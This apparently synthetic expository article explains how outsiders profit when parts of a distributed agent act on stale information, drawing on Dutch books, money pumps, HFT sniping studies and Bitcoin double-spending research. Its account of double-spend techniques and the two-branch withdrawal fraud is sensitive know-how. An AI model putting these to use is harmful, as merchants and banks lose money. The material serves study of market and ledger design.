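# Exploiting out-of-date information between the parts of a distributed agent

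## Stale information, sure losses and agents with many parts

A distributed agent acts through several parts that are some distance apart and can each act on local information. Examples are a bank with many branches and a computer service that runs in several data centres. News takes time to travel between the parts, and until it arrives, some of them act on out-of-date information. An outsider who notices this can sometimes profit at the agent's expense.

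In an invented example, a firm has trading desks in London and New York that trade the same share from a single account. Each desk publishes a quote, a standing public offer to buy the share at one price (the bid) or sell it at a slightly higher one (the ask). Both desks value the share at $100, so they bid $99 and ask $101. The half-spread is half the gap between these prices, here $1, and is the margin a desk keeps on each trade. Then news reaches London that raises the share's value to $105, so London changes its bid to $104 and its ask to $106. Before the news reaches New York, an outsider buys a share from New York at $101 and sells it to London at $104. The firm now has the same number of shares as before and $3 less in its account.

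Each desk's trade was reasonable given its own beliefs. New York sold the share for more than it thought it was worth, and London bought it for less than it thought it was worth. The outsider needed to know only the two quotes, not the news. He could have profited just as well from bad news by reversing the trades.

### Replicas, consistency and coordination

Each desk worked from its own record of the share's value. Computer scientists call such a record a replica, one of several copies that ought to agree. Stale state is information that has changed elsewhere but that a part still acts on, like the $100 in New York. Engineers accept this risk because copies at many sites keep a service fast, and keep it running when some machines cannot reach others, as All Things Distributed's *Eventually Consistent* (2008) explains, drawing on the design of Amazon's storage services.

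Consistency is a system's guarantee about how far, and how soon, its parts will agree about shared state. Under strong consistency, once an update is complete, every later read returns it, whichever copy the reader consults. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto add that "later" means later in real time, and that once one reader has seen the new value, no subsequent reader sees the old one. Eventual consistency guarantees only that if updates stop, all copies will at some point return the last value. All Things Distributed defines the "inconsistency window" as the period between an update and the moment when every observer is certain to see it. If nothing fails, the window's maximum length depends on factors such as communication delays, system load and the number of replicas.

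Suppose there are two replicas, and an update counts as complete only when both have recorded it. A reader can then consult either one and get the current value. If the update counts as complete as soon as one replica has it, a reader who consults the other may get the old value. To guarantee that readers get the current value, the number of replicas that must confirm an update plus the number a reader consults must exceed the total number of replicas, so that the two groups always overlap. London began trading on its new figure before New York had confirmed anything, so a reader at the firm who consults only New York may get the old figure.

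To do better, the desks would need coordination, meaning communication that parts must complete before one of them may act. *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) describes the idea as machines in a network exchanging information and waiting until they agree. Li and Lee (2025) point out in *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* that the waiting is the drawback.

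Not every act requires coordination. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) uses the example of an election with three voters and two candidates. When each candidate has one ballot and the third is outstanding, an official can safely announce that nobody has a majority yet, because any later result only adds to that statement. When the first two ballots agree, the official can name the winner without waiting for the third. Closing the polls early does require coordination, because it rules out results that were still possible. Hellerstein calls this kind of irrevocable decision a commitment, and locks and similar mechanisms exist to enforce such decisions. Parts that bind the agent without coordination may make commitments that the agent cannot keep together.

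### Credences, betting rates and Dutch books

Philosophers have studied sure losses since the 1920s, mostly using bets instead of shares. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. A betting rate is the ratio of price to prize at which someone will take either side of a bet. A person whose betting rate on some event is 0.25 will either buy or sell, for $25, a ticket that pays $100 if the event occurs. In market terms, the person's bid and ask are both $25.

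Being willing to take either side of a bet ties the bettor's rate to his credence. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, compare this to two children dividing a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses. A bettor who must name a price before he knows whether he will buy or sell has an incentive to name the price he considers fair. The comparison assumes small sums and a bettor who minds losing $100 exactly as much as he likes winning it.

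A Dutch book is a set of bets that a bettor would accept individually but that together lose him money whatever happens. Suppose someone has a betting rate of 0.6 on rain tomorrow and 0.5 on no rain. A bookmaker sells him a ticket on each outcome, for $60 and $50, and each ticket pays $100 if it wins. Exactly one will win, so he spends $110 and gets back $100. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a study of probabilistic reasoning in language models, writes the payoff of a single bet as *s*(1 − *q*) if the event occurs and −*sq* if it does not, where *q* is the rate and *s* is the stake, positive for buying and negative for selling. A Dutch book exists if some choice of stakes makes the total payoff negative in every outcome. In the example, rain gives 100(1 − 0.6) − 100(0.5) = −10, and no rain gives −100(0.6) + 100(1 − 0.5) = −10.

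The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the two theorems behind this. If a person's betting rates break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those rates, called a Dutch book, guarantees a loss. If the rates obey the rules, no finite set of bets does. Philosophers call rates that obey the rules coherent. Coherent rates are consistent with one another, but that is little evidence that they are accurate. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) makes the same point about prediction procedures. A Dutch book against a procedure shows that its valuations conflict with one another, but its predictions may still be accurate.

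The second theorem protects only a single set of rates, so two people with different rates can still be made to lose jointly. Pawitan and Lee retell a case that J. M. Ryder published in 1981, in which John's credence in an event is 0.25 and Patrick's is 0.15. An outsider buys a ticket that pays $100 if the event occurs from Patrick for $15 and sells one like it to John for $25. The outsider keeps $10 whether or not the event occurs, which is the difference in rates times the stake. This arrangement is called a double-agent Dutch book. Both men are coherent, and if they are strangers, their joint loss is nobody's concern. But if they are in regular contact and share their finances, Pawitan and Lee suggest, we could fairly call the pair incoherent. They also liken the two men to small markets offering different prices, a description that fits the London and New York desks.

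### The money pump

A sure loss can also come from preferences, with no disagreement about any fact. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns it to its starting point with less money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) sets its version in 1955. A university has offered a man a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). An associate professorship would pay $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship $6,000 (C). The man prefers A to B, because $500 does not make up for the lower rank, and B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 is enough to make up for the lower rank.

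He starts with contract A. The dean charges him a $20 bribe for each of three exchanges: A for C, C for B, and B for A. He prefers each new contract to the one he gives up, but he ends with the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

A man who sees the whole sequence coming can escape. He knows that at the third offer he would pay to turn B into A, so accepting the second offer would leave him with A at a further cost. He prefers C to that, so he declines. Gustafsson accepts this objection and reorders the offers. The man is first offered the chance to pay a small sum to keep A, and if he accepts, no further offers follow. If he declines, the dean offers B in exchange for A, and if he declines that too, C in exchange for A.

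Again he reasons backwards. At the last offer he would take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. The first is a choice between B and A at a slightly lower price, and he pays because he still prefers A. He has paid for something he already had, knowing what was coming. People usually blame his circular preferences, though philosophers dispute how much such a pump proves.

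### Sure and expected losses, and what the exploiter knows

In the trading example, the outsider kept $3 regardless of what the share did next. He could instead have bought from New York at $101 and held the share. Since it was now worth $105, he would have expected to gain $4, but the price might have fallen before he sold. If he had held the share, the firm's loss would have been an expected loss, which is an average over outcomes, some of which favour the firm. The outsider gave up $1 of expected gain for certainty, because he paid a half-spread to each desk instead of to one.

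The difference affects how strongly a loss suggests a flaw in the bettor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Richard Pettigrew's recent argument that people should match their credences to known chances. The bets in that argument yield only an expected loss, which the entry regards as weaker evidence of a flaw than a sure loss. The difference also matters for coordination. If both desks had left their old quotes up until they could switch together, the outsider would have found no gap between them to exploit, but anyone who knew the news could still have bought from either at $101.

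What the exploiter knows also matters, since a bookmaker who has already seen the result can beat anybody. Gustafsson concedes that losing to someone better informed "need not be a sign of irrationality". Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, agrees and adds that a bettor who knows a bet is offered only in certain circumstances learns something from the offer, and may decline it.

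The dean passes this test, since he needs to know only the professor's preferences. A trader who buys from New York because he has heard the news fails it. It is harder to say whether an outsider who only compares quotes passes. He knows both prices while each desk knows only its own, but together the two desks know everything he does.

Conitzer runs into a similar difficulty with two bettors who share an account, have the same preferences and cannot communicate. He argues that they will lose for sure if they follow evidential decision theory, on which each treats her own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. A single bookmaker dealing with both would know more than either, so he substitutes two bookmakers who share their own account and each know only what one bettor knows, and the bettors still lose. This is a reason to doubt that joint losses always depend on superior knowledge.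 However, Conitzer urges some scepticism about calling the pair irrational, and his result covers only followers of evidential decision theory.

### Two forms of attack

There are two main ways to exploit the information gap between an agent's parts. The first is to reach a part before an update does and deal with it on terms it would have withdrawn after the update. In latency arbitrage, for example, traders profit by acting on public information before others' quotes reflect it. Trading on a stale quote before its owner can cancel it is called sniping.

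The second is to obtain conflicting commitments from two parts. Imagine a bank with two branches, each holding its own copy of customers' balances. A customer with $100 in his account withdraws $100 at one branch while an accomplice withdraws $100 at the other. Each branch checks its own record, finds the money and pays, so the bank has paid out $200 against a balance of $100 before the branches compare records. The corresponding fraud with digital money is the double-spend, in which someone uses the same unit of money for two payments that cannot both be valid.

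In the first attack, the exploiter depends on a change that happens elsewhere and must act before news of it arrives. The agent can honour every trade, but at a loss. In the second, the exploiter makes the change himself, because the first withdrawal is the update that the second branch has not received. New York could lose at most the price movement less its half-spread on each share, whereas the bank could lose the whole second payment.

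The trading firm also raises the question of whether an agent with well-ordered preferences can be money-pumped because its parts disagree about the facts. Both desks want more money, and neither has circular preferences like the professor's. Yet an observer who saw only the shared account would see the firm sell a share for $101 and buy one back for $104, as if its preferences were circular. The outsider can repeat the trick only until the news reaches New York, while the dean has no such deadline. If such an agent can be pumped, an observer can't tell from a sure loss alone whether the cause is the agent's preferences or its failure to act as one.

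## How fast traders profit from stale quotes

Stock exchanges offer some of the best evidence on sniping, because their computers log failed attempts as well as successful ones. The traders involved are mostly high-frequency trading firms, whose computers react to price changes within millionths of a second. Some of these firms earn the half-spread by quoting, some snipe, and many do both.

### One snipe, step by step

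A firm quotes on an exchange by sending limit orders, which are offers to buy or sell a set quantity at a set price or better. The orders stay on the exchange's computer until someone trades against them or the firm cancels them.

In a hypothetical example, five equally fast firms trade shares in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Each share is worth $100. One firm offers to buy a share at $99.98 and to sell one at $100.02, and the other four wait. Then the price of S&P 500 futures (contracts on the index's future value) jumps in Chicago. A fund share is now worth $100.10, and all five firms see this at the same moment.

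The quoting firm sends a message to cancel its offer to sell at $100.02. Each of the other four sends an order to buy at that price. These are immediate-or-cancel orders, which the exchange either fills on arrival or discards. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, describe how such messages travel through the London Stock Exchange. Gateways check the messages, and a sequencer then puts them into a single line. They then reach the matching engine, the program that carries out trades, which handles messages about any one share one at a time.

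If the cancellation is first in line, the engine withdraws the offer and all four buy orders expire. If a buy order is first, its sender buys a share worth $100.10 for $100.02 and the quoting firm loses 8 cents. The other three orders expire, and the quoting firm is notified that it canceled too late.

Because the firms are equally fast, each of the five messages is equally likely to arrive first. The cancellation arrives first with probability 1/5, so a sniper hits the quote with probability 4/5. With *N* firms, one of them quoting, the probability that a sniper hits the quote is (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is 1/2 for two firms and 9/10 for ten. The quoting firm is as fast as each of its rivals, but it has to beat all of them to cancel in time.

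*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) attributes the profits from stale quotes to the design of exchanges. Exchanges treat time as continuous and process messages one by one, so someone has to come first even when everyone reacts to the same news at the same moment. In older theories of trading, by contrast, people profit from private information.

Unlike the New York desk in the earlier example, the quoting firm here knows everything the snipers know, but the offer it left at the exchange is out of date and will go on selling at $100.02 until the cancellation gets through. The offer is in effect a part of the firm that acts on stale state, though Budish, Cramton and Shim do not describe it that way. If so, an exploiter can succeed without knowing more than the agent does, as long as he reaches one of its parts before the agent can.

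### How sniping widens the spread

A quoting firm has to recover these losses from its other customers. In Budish, Cramton and Shim's model, investors arrive at random, wanting to buy or sell a share for reasons of their own, and each pays the quoting firm the half-spread, *h*. From time to time public news makes the share's value jump up or down by some amount *J*. A jump smaller than *h* does no harm, because a sniper would pay more in half-spread than he gained. The half-spread settles where

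*λ* × *h* = *μ* × Pr(*J* > *h*) × E[*J* − *h* | *J* > *h*].

Here *λ* is the number of investors who arrive per minute, so the left side is what the quoting firm earns from them per minute. On the right, *μ* is the number of jumps per minute and Pr(*J* > *h*) is the fraction of jumps that are large enough to snipe. The last term is the average profit from sniping one of those jumps, so the right side is the total prize for sniping per minute.

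The condition holds because any of the firms could either quote or snipe. On average, the quoting firm earns *λh* and loses (*N* − 1)/*N* of the prize, while each sniper wins 1/*N* of it. If quoting were more profitable, a sniper would offer a slightly narrower spread and take over the business, and if it were less profitable, the quoting firm would switch to sniping. The two must therefore be equally profitable, which means *λh* equals the whole prize.

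Suppose that four investors arrive per minute and that there are two jumps per minute, where half the jumps are 10 cents and half are 1 cent. A half-spread of 2 cents satisfies the condition, because the left side is 4 × 2 = 8 cents per minute and the right side is 2 × 1/2 × (10 − 2) = 8 cents per minute. With five firms, the quoting firm loses 4/5 of the prize, or 6.4 cents per minute, and keeps 1.6 cents. Each sniper also makes 1.6 cents per minute.

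With ten firms, each would make 0.8 cents per minute, but the half-spread would still be 2 cents. *N* does not appear in the condition, so more competition does not make trading cheaper. Investors pay 8 cents per minute in either case, and the firms divide it. A slightly faster firm could win far more than an equal share, so every firm has a reason to spend money on speed. Budish, Cramton and Shim argue that this spending eventually uses up the money the firms collect from investors.

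A slow firm can also quote, but snipers will always trade on its stale quotes before it can cancel them, so in the example it would earn 8 cents per minute and lose 8. Aquilina and colleagues show that, in general, slow firms break even at the same spread that makes fast firms indifferent between quoting and sniping.

### Futures and the matching fund

Budish, Cramton and Shim also studied real prices, from 2005 to 2011, of S&P 500 futures, which trade in Chicago, and of the largest fund tracking the index, which trades on exchanges near New York. Over a minute or more, the two prices moved together almost perfectly. Over 10 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), the correlation between their changes was only about 0.1, and over 1 millisecond it was close to zero. Both prices follow the same index, but over such short periods one often moves while the other does not.

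A fast trader can profit from this much as the outsider does in the London and New York example. When the futures rise first, he buys the fund and sells the futures, which locks in most of the difference. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Traders were closing the gap about 14 times faster, but profit per trade stayed roughly the same, which is what the model predicts.

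Budish, Cramton and Shim estimate that this one trade is worth about $75 million per year. It is hard to estimate a figure for markets as a whole from this because, as Aquilina and colleagues point out, researchers had measured a few trades they knew how to measure, and nobody could tell how typical those trades were.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market data record completed trades and changes to the list of standing orders. They show the sniper who won but not the ones who arrived too late, so a researcher cannot tell that there was a race. Aquilina and colleagues instead used the London Stock Exchange's message data, which include every failed attempt to trade or cancel. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain them from the exchange. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages about the shares of 350 large companies, over 43 trading days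 between August and October 2015.

An event counted as a race only if at least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market. At least one had to be trying to trade, and at least one attempt had to succeed and another fail. The second message also had to arrive too soon to be a response to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) to process a message and report the result, and the fastest traders took another 29 to react. Two messages separated by less than the sum of these times were presumably reactions to the same earlier news.

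A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of the UK's 100 largest listed companies, had 537 races per day, or about one per minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. The margins were so small that in about 4% of races the winning message had reached the exchange after a losing one and overtaken it inside the exchange's systems. A share's races took up a total of about 0.04 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about 22% of its trading volume.

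Six firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the trading against stale quotes but had posted only about 42% of the quotes that traders hit. Snipers won about 90% of races and cancellations about 10%. The average race had about three participants, so under the (*N* − 1)/*N* rule, cancellations would win about a third of the time if the quoting firm always raced and was as fast as the others. The paper does not make this comparison, but its data include a fact that may explain the gap. The average race included only 0.4 attempts to cancel, which fits a market where slower firms post many of the quotes and are too slow to join the race.

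The average race was worth only about £2 to the winner. In about 20% of races, the winner was losing money one second later because the price had moved back. In the terms introduced earlier, most of these snipes therefore caused an expected loss rather than a sure one.

Race profits totalled 0.42 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of all trading, or about £42 for every £1 million of shares traded. The effective spread, which is what investors pay to trade at once instead of waiting for a better price, was just over 3 basis points, and races accounted for about a third of it. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market design that eliminated sniping, such as frequent batch auctions, would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%. The reduction is less than a third because quoting firms recover some of their race losses from the half-spread that snipers pay them.

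They estimate race profits at about £60 million per year in the UK and about $5 billion per year in stock markets worldwide. The global estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race, and is much less certain than the London results. Daily race profits closely tracked trading volume in the London data, but the global estimate assumes that exchanges in other countries work much like London's did in the autumn of 2015. The researchers consider the cost too small to worry ordinary savers but significant for large investors.

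### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent work supports parts of this account without repeating the London measurement. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) uses data from the Chicago futures exchange CME to examine why orders reach the matching engine within microseconds of one another. It treats races as the leading hypothesis, but notes that testing it would require the times at which all participants entered their orders, and cites the London data as the example. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) faces the same difficulty, because public data show only the winners of races and so understate the competition. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) explains that researchers can see the losers on blockchains without a regulator's help, because failed attempts are public and cost money.

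*Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues, 2026) takes a less direct approach that covers far more stocks. The researchers trained a statistical model on 2009 Nasdaq data that identified high-frequency firms, then used it to estimate such firms' activity in 8,314 US stocks from 2010 to 2023. When opportunities to hit stale quotes were more common, fast firms traded against other people's quotes more and posted fewer quotes of their own, as the theory predicts. A one-standard-deviation increase in trading against quotes was associated with 38% wider spreads, and the same increase in posting quotes with 28% narrower spreads. The researchers caution against treating these figures as sharp causal effects, and much trading against quotes isn't sniping.

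Results from simulations are less settled. In an influential 2016 model by Wah and Wellman, an arbitrageur sees prices on two exchanges at once, while each of the other traders sees one exchange's prices only after a delay. They found that the arbitrageur reduced the other traders' total gains. In *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage*, Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2026) could reproduce the general pattern only after consulting code that the original team had released with a later paper. Many of the conclusions depended on one detail of the simulated traders' strategy. When Ratliff-Crain and colleagues interpreted that detail differently, splitting the market across two exchanges left traders better off in most experiments.

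### The US consolidated quote

Another estimate of fast traders' gains from old prices is far smaller. US shares trade on 17 exchanges, and a central processor combines their quotes into a National Best Bid and Offer, the highest bid and lowest ask available anywhere. In 2015 and 2016, the combined quote came out about 1.1 milliseconds after an exchange changed its price, while firms that bought data directly from the exchanges learned of the change within tens of microseconds. These firms could profit from anyone whose trade was priced using the outdated combined quote.

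Bartlett and McCrary (2019) measured those profits in *How Rigged Are Stock Markets?*. According to *Engineered Simultaneity* (Borrill, 2026), they found that the combined quote matched one computed from direct data 97% of the time, and that the gains came to only $14.4 million on $3.7 trillion of trading. That is about 0.04 basis points, roughly a tenth of the London figure.

Bartlett and McCrary measured the effect of one delay, between the direct data and the combined quote, whereas the London study measured what firms gain by being first at a single exchange. As Borrill points out, London has no combined quote. If the US processor became instantaneous, the gains that Bartlett and McCrary measured would disappear, but firms would still race to each exchange's matching engine. Similarly, in the UK, an earlier study cited by Aquilina and colleagues estimated potential profits from stale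 reference prices in dark pools, private trading venues that can take their prices from public exchanges, at about £4.2 million per year, compared with £60 million for races.

Borrill objects that Bartlett and McCrary's benchmark also depends on where it is computed, because prices take time to travel and observers in different places will correctly compute different best quotes. This is a good reason not to call either figure the "true" quote, but it doesn't show that investors lost more than $14.4 million through this delay.

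US regulators may soon abandon the rule that makes the combined quote binding. On June 11, 2026, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2026) proposed rescinding Rule 611, the order protection rule, which requires trading venues to prevent trades at prices worse than those displayed elsewhere. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said the aim was to simplify the market and reduce costs. The proposal would also rescind Rule 610(e), which prohibits locked and crossed markets (WilmerHale, *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule*, 2026). A market is crossed when the bid on one exchange is higher than the ask on another, as when London bid $104 and New York asked $101.

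Comments were due by August 17, 2026, according to Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026). Borrill, whose paper draws on a September 2026 discussion, still describes the rescission as a proposal. Even if the SEC adopts it, races at individual exchanges should continue, because they depend on who arrives first and not on the combined quote.

### One market maker on several exchanges

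Races at a single exchange are only a loose analogy for a distributed agent whose parts disagree. The racers are mostly separate firms, so when one snipes another, the profit and the loss belong to different owners. The London study's main count treats trading desks within one firm as separate participants, so a firm may have competed with itself in some races. But when one desk snipes another desk of the same firm, money only moves between the firm's own accounts.

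A closer analogy is a market maker that quotes the same shares on several exchanges. A market maker is a firm that makes its living by quoting, and it uses several exchanges because it can't know where the next customer will appear. *Duplicated Orders, Swift Cancellations, and Fast Market Making in Fragmented Markets* (Degryse, De Winne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trader who wants to buy one unit of a share, bids for it on two exchanges, and intends to cancel one bid as soon as the other is filled. In *Liquidity*, an early draft, van Kervel (2012) argued that such duplicates make the market look deeper than it is, because a customer who adds up the offers on every exchange counts some of them twice. In the published version, *Competition for Order Flow with Fast and Slow Traders*, van Kervel (2015) found that trades on one exchange are followed by sizeable cancellations on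 others.

Those cancellations could come from duplicate orders, but a market maker may also have been willing to trade on every exchange at once, then learned something from the first trade and changed its prices. To tell these explanations apart, Degryse and colleagues followed individual traders across exchanges. They used European regulators' data on 91 stocks in May 2013, which gave each trader the same anonymous identity on every exchange. They measured how much of a trader's standing orders disappeared from one exchange within about 10 milliseconds of a fill on another, excluding reductions due to trades.

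After selling 100 shares on one exchange, the average trader withdrew offers for about 19 shares from each other exchange where it had similar orders, or about 59 shares counting all exchanges together. Over the next 10 milliseconds traders withdrew slightly more on average, whereas traders who were only changing their prices should have replaced the old orders. Duplication is therefore the more likely explanation, although a trader who waited longer before quoting again would look the same in the data. The withdrawn orders made up only about 4% of the quantity on display, or about 9% if all the orders that traded in the same few milliseconds were duplicates too.

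A market maker can lose more to snipers when it posts the same offer on several exchanges. Suppose it offers 100 shares at $100.02 on each of three exchanges but wants to sell only 100 in total. Good news then raises the shares' value to $100.10. If snipers buy on all three exchanges before the market maker can cancel, it loses $24, compared with $8 if it had posted on only one. Degryse and colleagues cite a model by Baldauf and Mollner in which trading across several exchanges exposes fast firms' standing orders to snipers in this way.

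This is still an expected loss, but it would become a sure one if the market maker updated its quotes one exchange at a time. If it raised its bid to $100.08 on one exchange while its old offer at $100.02 was still open on another, an outsider could buy at $100.02 and sell at $100.08, as with the London and New York desks. The market maker can prevent this by waiting for confirmation that all its old offers are gone before it raises any bid. Degryse and colleagues' measure counts orders that traders withdrew, so it doesn't measure how often a single firm's quotes cross like this.

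A market maker with duplicate orders can also lose money when there has been no news. Some traders use smart order routers, programs that can send orders to several exchanges at once. A buyer using one can take all three offers before the market maker cancels any of them. The market maker has then sold 300 shares when it wanted to sell 100, and has to buy 200 back, probably at a higher price because other traders have seen the demand. Malinova and Park studied trades like this in Canada. According to a summary by Degryse and colleagues, they found that other fast traders quickly followed with trades in the same direction, while market makers raced to cancel their remaining orders.

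Market makers seem to take account of this danger. Degryse and colleagues found less duplication when smart order routers were especially active, and less in stocks with volatile prices. A buyer who takes all three offers resembles the customer who withdraws the same $100 at two bank branches, because he trades on the other exchanges before news of his own first trade reaches them. But the market maker can honor all three offers by buying more shares, so it loses only the extra cost of the 200 it didn't mean to sell.

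## How the same coin is spent twice on a replicated ledger

A digital coin is information, so its owner can sign it over to two people as easily as to one. Cash doesn't have this problem, since a customer who hands over a banknote no longer has it. Only one of the two digital payments can stand, and a merchant who accepted the other can't correct the mistake the way a market maker that sells too many shares can, by buying some back.

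The traditional solution is a central record, like a bank's, which one company checks before approving each payment. In *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that proposed the currency, Nakamoto objected that everyone then depends on that company. Without such a company, a payee must know about every earlier payment to be sure that a coin is unspent. Nakamoto therefore proposed a public ledger, an ordered list of all payments, with copies on many computers that no single organization controls. Each copy is a replica in the sense used earlier, and the copies take time to agree.

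### How copies of the ledger agree

To pay someone, a coin's owner signs a message transferring the coin and sends it to a few nodes, the computers that keep copies of the ledger. These nodes pass the message on to others. Each node checks the signature and confirms that its copy of the ledger shows the coin as unspent. If two payments spend the same coin, a node keeps whichever arrives first and ignores the other. Neither payment is in the ledger yet.

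Some nodes, called miners, gather waiting payments into blocks and compete to add them to the ledger. To add a block, a miner must solve a puzzle by trial and error. The puzzle's difficulty adjusts so that someone succeeds about every ten minutes on average, and the winner receives new coins. Each block contains a code computed from the block before it, so the blocks form a chain. Anyone who wants to change an old block must solve its puzzle again, and then the puzzles of all the blocks after it.

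Sometimes two miners finish a block at nearly the same moment. Some nodes receive one block first, some receive the other, and the chain splits into two branches. Each node works on the branch it received first but keeps the other in case it grows longer. When a miner extends one branch, the nodes on the shorter one switch to it. (Strictly, nodes follow the branch that took the most computing work, which is usually the longest.)

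No branch can contain two conflicting payments, but one branch can contradict another, as Rosenfeld (2012) points out in *Analysis of hashrate-based double-spending*. While a split lasts, two copies of the ledger can show different owners for the same coin even though both follow the rules. Rosenfeld calls this a problem of synchronization. People need to be able to tell when one of two conflicting payments has become final, but it doesn't matter which one.

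Nodes' copies of the ledger usually disagree only briefly. Doger, Ulukus and Akar (2024), in *Double Spending Analysis of Nakamoto Consensus for Time-Varying Mining Rates*, cite a study in which half of Bitcoin's nodes received a new block within 6.5 seconds, while 5% took more than 40. The ledger resembles an eventually consistent system, except that a node may have to withdraw payments its copy has already shown as accepted. Merchants therefore count confirmations. A payment has one confirmation when it appears in a block and gains another with each later block.

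### Paying two merchants before the copies agree

Some merchants can't wait for a block, because a customer at a vending machine or a fast-food counter expects the goods within seconds. Bitcoin's developers encouraged these merchants to accept a payment as soon as it reached their node, with no confirmations. Karame, Androulaki and Čapkun (2012), in *Double-Spending Fast Payments in Bitcoin*, tested how safe this was.

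A dishonest customer can try to spend the same coin twice by signing two payments, one to a merchant and the other to a second merchant or an address of his own. He arranges for the first payment to reach the merchant's node while the second reaches most of the other nodes. The merchant sees a valid payment and hands over the goods. But most miners have the second payment, and one of them will probably put it in the next block. After that, every node rejects the first payment because the coin has already been spent.

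For the double spend to work, the merchant's node must receive the payment to the merchant before the conflicting one, a miner must confirm the conflicting one, and the customer must have the goods before the merchant finds out. The customer needs no mining power.

Karame and colleagues ran ten nodes in Europe, North America, South America and Asia, and made about 500 attempts to double-spend, using a total of 20 bitcoins. They controlled both the attacker and the merchants, so nobody else could lose money. One or two helper nodes sent out the conflicting payment between one second before and two seconds after the payment to the merchant. The merchant's node had 8, 40 or 125 connections to other nodes.

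The attack was tried ten times with each combination of settings. Of the seven combinations listed in the summary, six worked every time and the seventh worked nine times out of ten. The attack succeeded less often when the conflicting payment was sent later, because more nodes had by then received the version sent to the merchant. With a single helper that was no better connected than the merchant, about half the attempts succeeded. The merchant got no warning, because Bitcoin's software did not display an error when a second payment spending the same coin arrived.

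A merchant can try to detect the fraud by listening for a few seconds before handing over the goods. When the attacker sent the two payments at almost the same time, a node took about 3.4 seconds on average to receive both. But nodes don't pass on a payment that conflicts with one they already hold. If all of the merchant's neighbors received the payment to the merchant first, the merchant will never receive the conflicting one, however long it listens. Karame and colleagues found settings in which this happened every time. In those settings, the attack succeeded in only 5% to 13% of attempts, but the merchant detected none of them. Listening worked much better for a merchant with more than 100 connections. The researchers proposed that nodes should forward conflicting payments instead of dropping them, so that the merchant would learn of the fraud.

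These success rates apply to Bitcoin's software in 2012, but the underlying weakness is more general. A merchant who accepts an unconfirmed payment relies on one copy of the waiting list, and the customer can partly control what it contains.

### Erasing a payment with a longer chain

Merchants who wait for confirmations are safe from this trick, but an attacker with enough computing power can still cheat them. He pays the merchant while secretly mining his own branch from a point before the payment, and in that branch the same coin goes back to him. The merchant waits for the agreed number of confirmations and ships the goods. If the secret branch becomes longer than the public one, the attacker publishes it. All the nodes then switch to it, as the rules require, and the payment to the merchant disappears from the ledger.

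An attacker can use a competing branch only to take back money he recently spent. Honest nodes would reject the branch if it created coins or took money that was never his.

Nakamoto calculated the attacker's chance of success. Let *q* be the attacker's share of the network's computing power and *p* = 1 − *q* the honest miners' share. The attacker finds the next block with probability *q*, regardless of who found the last one.

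Suppose an attacker is one block behind and never gives up, and let *x* be his chance of ever catching up. With probability *q*, he catches up on the next block. With probability *p*, he falls another block behind and must make up two, which he does with probability *x*². So *x* = *q* + *px*², and if *q* is less than *p*, then *x* = *q*/*p*. From *d* blocks behind, his chance is (*q*/*p*)^*d*. An attacker with 10% of the computing power has a 1/9 chance of making up one block, but only about 1 chance in 59,000 of making up five.

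He will usually have found some blocks by the time the merchant ships, however. If the merchant waits for *z* blocks and the honest miners find them in the average time, the attacker finds *λ* = *zq*/*p* blocks on average in the same period. The chance that he finds exactly *k* is then *λ*^*k* *e*^(−*λ*)/*k*!, which statisticians call a Poisson distribution. Nakamoto combines the two steps:

*P* = 1 − Σ (from *k* = 0 to *z*) [*λ*^*k* *e*^(−*λ*)/*k*!] × [1 − (*q*/*p*)^(*z* − *k*)].

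Each term in the sum is the chance that the attacker has found *k* blocks, multiplied by the chance that he never makes up the remaining *z* − *k*. The sum is therefore his chance of failing, and subtracting it from 1 gives his chance of success.

In the smallest case, the merchant waits for one block. If the attacker has 10% of the power, *λ* is 1/9. There is an 89.48% chance that he has found no blocks yet. He then has a 1/9 chance of catching up, which adds 9.94 percentage points to his total chance of success. There is a 10.52% chance that he has already found at least one block, which Nakamoto counts as success. His total chance is 20.46%.

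### Rosenfeld's correction

Nakamoto's assumption that the honest miners take the average time is slightly wrong. Mining depends on luck, and when the honest miners are slow, the attacker has longer to work in secret. Rosenfeld removes the assumption by counting blocks instead of time. The chance that the attacker has found *m* blocks when the honest miners find their *n*th is

C(*m* + *n* − 1, *m*) × *p*^*n* × *q*^*m*,

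where C(*m* + *n* − 1, *m*) is the number of orders in which those blocks could have come. This expression, a negative binomial distribution, replaces the Poisson one. Rosenfeld also requires the attacker to get ahead instead of merely drawing level, but gives him one block to start with. These two changes cancel out, so the results are comparable.

| Attacker's share | Blocks waited for | Nakamoto | Rosenfeld |
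|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0.09% | 0.18% |
| 10% | 10 | 0.0001% | 0.0008% |
| 30% | 5 | 17.7% | 19.8% |
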